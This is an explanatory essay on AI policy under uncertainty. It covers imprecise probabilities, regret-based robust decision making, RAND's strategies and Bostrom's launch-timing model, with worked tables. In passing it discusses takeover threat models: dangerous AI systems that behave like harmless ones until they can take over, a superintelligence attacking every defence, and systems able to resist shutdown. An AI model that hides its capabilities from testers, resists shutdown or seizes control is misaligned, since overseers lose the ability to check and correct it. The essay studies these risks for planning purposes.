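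Another argument for exact numbers is that superforecasters' precise probabilities do better than chance on difficult questions about world politics. DiGiovanni accepts this but points out that it shows only that some precision helps in that field, and not how much is justified for the far future.

### A range of probabilities

DiGiovanni prefers imprecise probabilities, which express a belief as a range or, more exactly, a set of probability distributions. An example by the philosopher Adam Elga, quoted in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022), shows their appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary.

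If one person holds a range of probabilities, the two ends of the range update as the sceptic's and the worried person's priors do. Someone whose range is 10% to 90% applies Bayes' rule to every probability in it. Ten years of weak evidence moves the range to between 22% and 96%, and the strong observation narrows it to between 92% and 99.9%. A range that starts at 0 to 100% never narrows, because no evidence moves either end.

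DiGiovanni suggests starting with the maximality rule when making decisions. Under this rule, a person prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in their range. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. Someone with a range of 10% to 90% should take it. If it is worth taking only above 40%, the rule doesn't rank it against doing nothing.

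This can leave many options unranked. *A note against the maximality rule*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a person who thinks the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk is between 45% and 65%. Suppose a pause that reduces the risk is worth 1 and a pause that increases it is worth −1. Supporting the pause then has an expected value of −0.1 at the low end of the range and 0.3 at the high end. Opposing it has an expected value of 0.1 at the low end and −0.3 at the high end, and doing nothing is worth 0. No option is better than another across the whole range, so the rule permits all three.

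The critic objects that the rule uses only the ends of the range. Three-quarters of this range is above 50%, which seems a reason to support the pause. DiGiovanni would reply that this reasoning assumes every probability in the range is equally plausible, which again requires the principle of indifference. If people had good grounds for weighting the probabilities, they wouldn't have needed a range.

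The person in this example would also be slow to respond to small pieces of evidence. DiGiovanni imagines someone who can't say whether a pause would help and then hears that signatures on an open letter supporting one have risen from 34,000 to 40,000. That is some evidence for a pause, so every probability in the range should rise a little, but the rise may not be enough to lift the whole range above 50%.

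DiGiovanni admits that the ends of a range are also somewhat arbitrary, since nobody can say why their range should start at 45% rather than 42%. He still thinks two slightly arbitrary numbers misrepresent a person's knowledge less than one very arbitrary number does. He also accepts that maximality gives little guidance to someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live. He attributes this to the ambition of that goal, because the rule works well for ordinary goals such as avoiding injury, where walking blindly into the road is more dangerous than staying on the pavement under any plausible probabilities.

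The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition in August for critiques of DiGiovanni's wider argument that people who try to benefit everyone impartially have no clue which actions do so. It attracted 76 essays, but the judges said their minds had not changed significantly and withheld a prize of up to $50,000 (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because two of the three judges were DiGiovanni himself and Jesse Clifton, who had developed it with him.

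Reporting a range is more honest when two people with the same evidence would give probabilities of 10% and 90%. A single number makes it easier to choose, but only because somebody has already used judgement to settle the disagreement between the priors. A range makes choosing hardest for decisions like a pause, where people disagree about whether an action would help or do harm.

### Uncertainty and safety

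The economist Tyler Cowen would give neither a number nor a range. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He writes that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" and that all specific scenarios are unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society will hold together. He concludes that we should "take the plunge" with AI.

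Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to conclude that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He gives the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Having no idea what the aliens wanted would not be a reason to relax.

If we listed a hundred things the aliens might want, and only one was to kill us, that wouldn't make the danger 1%, because the scenarios aren't equally likely or equally specific. Past cases don't settle the question either. The record of inventions is reassuring, but according to Alexander, a more intelligent species in the human line has wiped out the one before it about a dozen times.

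Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't make a bad outcome unlikely, but his own rule for total uncertainty has a similar weakness. He says you should give a probability of 50% to any statement you know nothing about, such as that "bloxors" are "greeblic". If someone knew nothing about the aftermath of an intelligence explosion, the rule would give 50% each to extinction, people surviving in poor conditions and people flourishing, which adds up to 150%. Alexander didn't use the rule for AI. He said he had thought about the question a lot, and put the chance of extinction at 33%.

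Cowen's essay also contains an argument that Alexander does not quote. Cowen imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change that most Americans grew up in is ending anyway. In his view, the only choice is whether the upheaval comes with the benefits of AI.

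This is a better argument than the one Alexander attacks, because it compares two uncertain futures. But a turbulent world without superintelligence might still be much safer than one with it, and someone who is agnostic about both can't rule that out. Cowen is agnostic about extinction, but his case for going ahead depends on several forecasts. He expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, thinks AI could prolong American dominance, and sees no prospect of international cooperation.

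### Who has to justify a small probability

Some people think the exact probability hardly matters as long as it isn't negligible. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. His example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, according to which extinction risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay low. If that is true, surviving this century could secure an enormous future.

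David Thorstad, who also criticised the power-seeking theorems, calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". Under the strong version of the hypothesis, the risk is perhaps 10% to 20% this century, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad thinks that a claim with so many parts should start with a very small probability, and that anyone who gives it 1% has to argue for that figure.

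He compares it with a hypothesis on which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, which he would give less than 1 chance in $10^{100}$. There are countless strong claims about the distant future, and most are incompatible with one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. Repeating the gambit also makes a conclusion much less likely. If a conclusion depends on a dozen independent claims that each have a 1% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 1 in $10^{24}$.

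Yetter Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him, and that the 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works. He argued that people can ignore the time of perils hypothesis only if its probability is negligible, so showing that it is probably false is not enough. He added that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so neither side can treat its own prior as the default and demand that the other do all the arguing. He also held that refusing to give a probability amounts to giving zero.

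Yetter Chappell is right that "probably false" isn't enough when the stakes are very high, and Thorstad is right that the 1% still needs support. Their dispute about the burden of proof is really about priors, and it is easy to underestimate how far apart those can be. Someone who starts at 1% needs one observation with a likelihood ratio of about 100 to reach even odds. Someone who starts at 1 in $10^{100}$ needs fifty independent observations of that strength.

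A prior that low is reasonable for the story about the carols because that story is so specific, but it's too low for the broad claim that a superintelligence would kill most people, which could come true in many ways. Someone who gave that claim 1 chance in $10^{100}$ would have to be far surer of their reasoning than anyone can be that they added up a column of figures correctly.

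## Planning without a settled forecast

A government has to decide what to do about AI while its advisers still disagree about the risk by factors of ten or a hundred. RAND addressed this situation in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (2026). According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) in his newsletter, *Import AI 473*, RAND advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. RAND calls this a Freedom of Action strategy.

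RAND treats five questions as open, and the best policy depends on the answers:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits? | Buy time, build defences and invest in resilience | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI systems coexist stably? | Building advanced AI looks better | Restrain AI or find another way to protect civilisation |
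| Can people cooperate to restrain AI development? | Cooperative strategies become available | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense for a country that can stay ahead | No country can dictate terms to the others |
| Can governments suppress AI programmes at home and abroad? | They can deter dangerous development | Some developers can press ahead while others hold back |

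Even if each question has only a yes-or-no answer, there are 32 combinations of answers. RAND describes seven strategies suited to different combinations. The United States could leave safety to markets and competition, try to dominate AI development, or build superintelligence jointly with a group of countries that includes China. It could prepare for coexistence through voluntary commitments, independent testing and incident reports. It could seek a verified worldwide halt, or stop its own most advanced work and prevent other countries from continuing theirs, destroying their programmes if necessary. If all else failed, it could build scattered, self-sufficient settlements hardened against AI attack.

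Freedom of Action doesn't choose among these. It has four elements that would be useful under several of them:

- safety research, tools that help people keep control, and preparation for economic and social disruption
- better knowledge of AI systems and computing power at home and abroad, and technology for verifying agreements
- reform of the national security agencies so that they can use AI and cope with its effects
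- better information for citizens, firms and officials, and emergency plans written in advance

Verification technology, for instance, would help police a worldwide halt or a joint project with China. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) had already proposed something like the first two elements as work that people with opposing views about AI could do together.

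Keeping options open still involves a choice, because some options expire. Clark thinks the US government's current strategy is mostly to leave safety to competition. If the government spends five years building the ability to halt AI development while companies proceed as fast as they can, it has followed that strategy for five years. That may be acceptable if the danger is far off, but if it is close, a halt may no longer be possible by the time the government is ready to organise one.

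### How robust decision making works

The 2003 RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes describes a more explicit way to compare policies without agreed probabilities. Analysts now call this method robust decision making.

Planners without a settled forecast can begin by listing the available policies. They use a computer model to generate many futures, often thousands, by varying everything they are unsure about. For each policy in each future, they calculate its regret, which is the best policy's payoff in that future minus this policy's payoff. Next, they look for the conditions in which a promising policy does badly, change the policy to deal with those conditions, and run the test again. Finally, they choose signposts, which are observations that would be a reason to change course later.

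In an invented example, a government can race ahead with AI, halt it, or allow progress in stages that it can reverse. There are three possible futures. Each cell gives the payoff, with the regret in brackets:

| Policy | No explosion | Explosion, good outcome | Explosion, bad outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 10 (0) | 100 (0) | −100 (100) | 100 |
| Halt | 0 (10) | 0 (100) | 0 (0) | 100 |
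| Staged progress | 7 (3) | 70 (30) | −20 (20) | 30 |

Staged progress is not the best policy in any of the futures, but it is close to the best in each. Its largest regret comes in the good outcome, because caution delays the benefits. The government might therefore revise the policy so that each stage begins as soon as the systems pass agreed tests. If that raised the payoff in the good outcome from 70 to 80, the largest regret would fall to 20.

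Lempert and colleagues reached a similar policy in their example of economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Fixed policies did badly in many futures. A policy that set near-term targets for pollution, and relaxed them if they proved too expensive, did much better.

No computer model of the aftermath of an intelligence explosion deserves this sort of trust, so planners also use games. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws lessons from 26 games about severe economic disruption caused by AI. The participants identified what a government would need when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". Games like these can expose a gap in a plan, but they can't show how likely it is to matter.

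### When a rough range is enough

The example also shows how precise a probability has to be. Suppose an explosion happens, and $p$ is the chance that its outcome is bad. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{racing: } 100 - 200p \qquad \text{staging: } 70 - 90p \qquad \text{halting: } 0$$

Staging has the highest expected payoff when $p$ is between about 27% and 78%. Someone who puts the risk at 30% and someone who puts it at 75% should therefore support the same policy, even though they disagree about the future. The same is true of someone whose estimate is a range, if the whole range lies between those limits. People at 10% and 90% would still disagree about policy, since the first would race and the second would halt.

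The best choice also depends on how likely an explosion is. If the chance is 10%, staging beats racing only when $p$ is above 52%, and halting is never best, because the government would probably be giving up ordinary benefits for nothing.

A signpost is useful if it can move $p$ out of the range. For someone who starts at 50%, a test result with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a bad outcome raises $p$ to 80%, which justifies halting. An equally strong result in the other direction lowers it to 20%, which justifies racing. People with opposite priors would need much stronger evidence to reach agreement. But if dangerous and harmless systems behave identically until one of them can take over, no test can provide even a likelihood ratio of 4, and the government would go through every stage without learning whether to continue.

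### Bostrom's calculation of when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the opposite approach and calculates when to proceed from explicit probabilities. He asks what would be best for people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, and the only alternative is never to launch it, then launching increases life expectancy when

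$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

It also depends on how much people care about the distant future. Economists often discount future benefits, counting each year as worth slightly less than the one before. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The threshold then falls from 97% to 44%.

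People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom compares this to a patient with heart disease who might wait for a better surgeon but could die in the meantime. Let $m_0$ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40), $m_1$ the yearly risk afterwards (1/1400), and $k$ the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Without discounting, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

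$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{k + m_0}$$

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, $k$ is about 0.105 and $P^*$ is about 19%. Above that level, another year of research saves more expected life than ordinary deaths cost. These are the resulting delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
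| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 26 years | 15 years | 4.7 years |

For a starting risk of 50%, the recommended delay is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. Bostrom points out that a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow. But the advice can change completely with the discount rate. At a rate of 3%, someone who faces a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait about 29 years instead of launching now.

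For many settings, Bostrom favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This resembles the staged policy in the example, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers.

Bostrom's paper is partly a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms. His calculation doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger. If the risk is 99% and research barely reduces it, never launching is also the best choice in his model. At MIRI's figure of more than 90%, whether to ever launch depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, and MIRI's argument gives a reason to doubt that anyone could know how quickly that happens. If safety methods must work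 the first time a system is able to take over, no earlier trial can show that the risk has fallen from 90% to 19%.

The calculation counts only expected years of life, so it would also justify killing 97% of people today if the other 3% could then live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and thinks he might not live to 65 because of the race to build AI.

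People also care about more than their own lifespans. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter accepts that wanting one's children to have happy lives is a reason to wait longer, but notes that wanting the same for one's parents is a reason to hurry. Bostrom leaves future generations out of the paper. Including them could reverse its conclusion, since extinction would prevent all of their lives. He argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

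### Preparation that can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who predicted that an intelligence explosion would set off technology and industrial explosions, also considered how much people need to do beforehand. One argument for doing very little is that people could leave most other problems to superintelligence, which, if it goes well, could solve them better than people can now.

They think waiting for AI to help is right for many problems but not for two kinds. Some problems, such as a small group using AI to seize power or a new type of biological weapon, arrive before AI can help. For others, the chance to act disappears early. Countries that don't yet know which of them will lead in AI might agree to share power or resources in space, because each could lose. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign, so superintelligent advice on a fair agreement would come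 too late.

Early work of this kind is often cheap. In the invented example, suppose a preparation costs 1 in every future and reduces the loss from a bad outcome under the staged policy from 20 to 10. It is worth doing if the overall chance of a bad outcome is above 10%, or above 1% if it costs only 0.1. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) recommends beginning with "no-regret steps". Few steps fit that description exactly, since the money is wasted in some futures, but a cheap step can be worth taking even if the bad outcome is unlikely.

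In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question whether to plan around an explosion in AI capability. They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. The executives therefore promise a century of progress in a few years, and these critics concentrate on slowing the technology.

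Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Sceptics often end their argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether people could speed up the trials too, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations and reforming the regulators.

Some advocates of resilience call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Resilience is society's ability to absorb an attack or accident and recover. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they consider it unrealistic to prevent every misuse. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of any national strategy for competing in AI, which might appeal to governments more interested in competition.

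Resilience is useful in a wide range of futures, including those without an intelligence explosion. A hospital that can run without its computers is better prepared for a criminal with an AI model, a rogue AI agent or a power cut. Resilience would help much less against a superintelligence that wanted to take over and could attack every defence at once. Someone who thinks that outcome is more likely than not has reason to put prevention first.

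Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they are trying to measure it. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. This is evidence that full automation had not arrived when the tests were run. It is consistent with METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, because people there still direct the research. Repeating the tests on each new generation of models could provide one of the signposts that a staged policy needs.

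### Assumptions hidden in the payoffs

A planner who avoids forecasting probabilities still has to choose the payoffs and the list of futures. Small changes to the invented example show how much depends on those choices:

| Change to the example | Policy with the smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|
| None | Staging (30) |
| Staging loses 80 instead of 20 in the bad outcome | Staging (80) |
| The bad outcome is 100 times worse for racing and staging | Halting (100) |
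| In a fourth future, a rival builds a dangerous AI first unless the government races: racing pays 50, halting −100, staging −60 | Racing (100) |

In the second row, the government can't really reverse the stages. Staging still has the smallest maximum regret, but no value of $p$ now gives it the highest expected payoff. Racing is better when $p$ is below 50%, and halting is better when it is above. One mistake listed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the notes to a July 2026 interview with the philosopher, is choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than one that maximises impact. In this row, those two criteria favour different plans. Another mistake on the list is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

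The third row might represent someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the original payoffs suggest. Staging then has the highest expected payoff only if the chance of extinction, $p$, is between about 0.4% and 3.4%. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100, assuming AGI, was 1%, and the AI experts' was 6%. With the third row's payoffs, someone who accepts the 1% estimate should choose staging and someone who accepts the 6% estimate should choose halting, whereas with the original payoffs both should make the same choice.

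Adding a policy that nobody would choose can even change which policy ranks best by largest regret. A reckless crash programme, for example, might have payoffs of 0 without an explosion, 200 in the good outcome and −500 in the bad one. Its largest regret is 500, so it is the worst choice by this measure. But adding it to the original three policies doubles the best possible payoff in the good outcome, which raises staging's largest regret to 130 and leaves racing's at 100. Racing now ranks best, although the original policies' payoffs and the possible outcomes are the same as before.

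Robust decision making partly addresses this problem by treating the payoffs as uncertain too. Analysts can repeat the comparison with many sets of payoffs and report which assumptions change the result. The two sides can then argue about a narrower question, such as whether a government could shut down an AI system after the second stage. They could test that on today's systems, although a successful shutdown now would be weak evidence about a system able to resist. More runs will not cover a future that none of the analysts thought of, just as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did not anticipate that lithium-7 would add to its yield.

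Irreversible choices are the hardest to handle for any plan that relies on changing course. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights can't recall every copy. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders should weigh their own country's interests only within those limits. This would rule out a race with a high chance of killing everyone, however large the national advantage. But every policy carries some risk of an irreversible catastrophe, including a halt that a rival ignores, so leaders would still have to decide how much risk to accept and estimate whether a policy exceeds that limit.

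In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States give priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient, rather than race or slow AI down. This avoids irreversible steps the government might take itself, but doesn't prevent AI companies from taking such steps while the government rides out the change.

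Waiting also causes irreversible losses. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 620 million over a ten-year halt. A superintelligence might have saved many of them or killed everyone. The invented example gives halting a payoff of zero, which assumes that these two possibilities cancel out.
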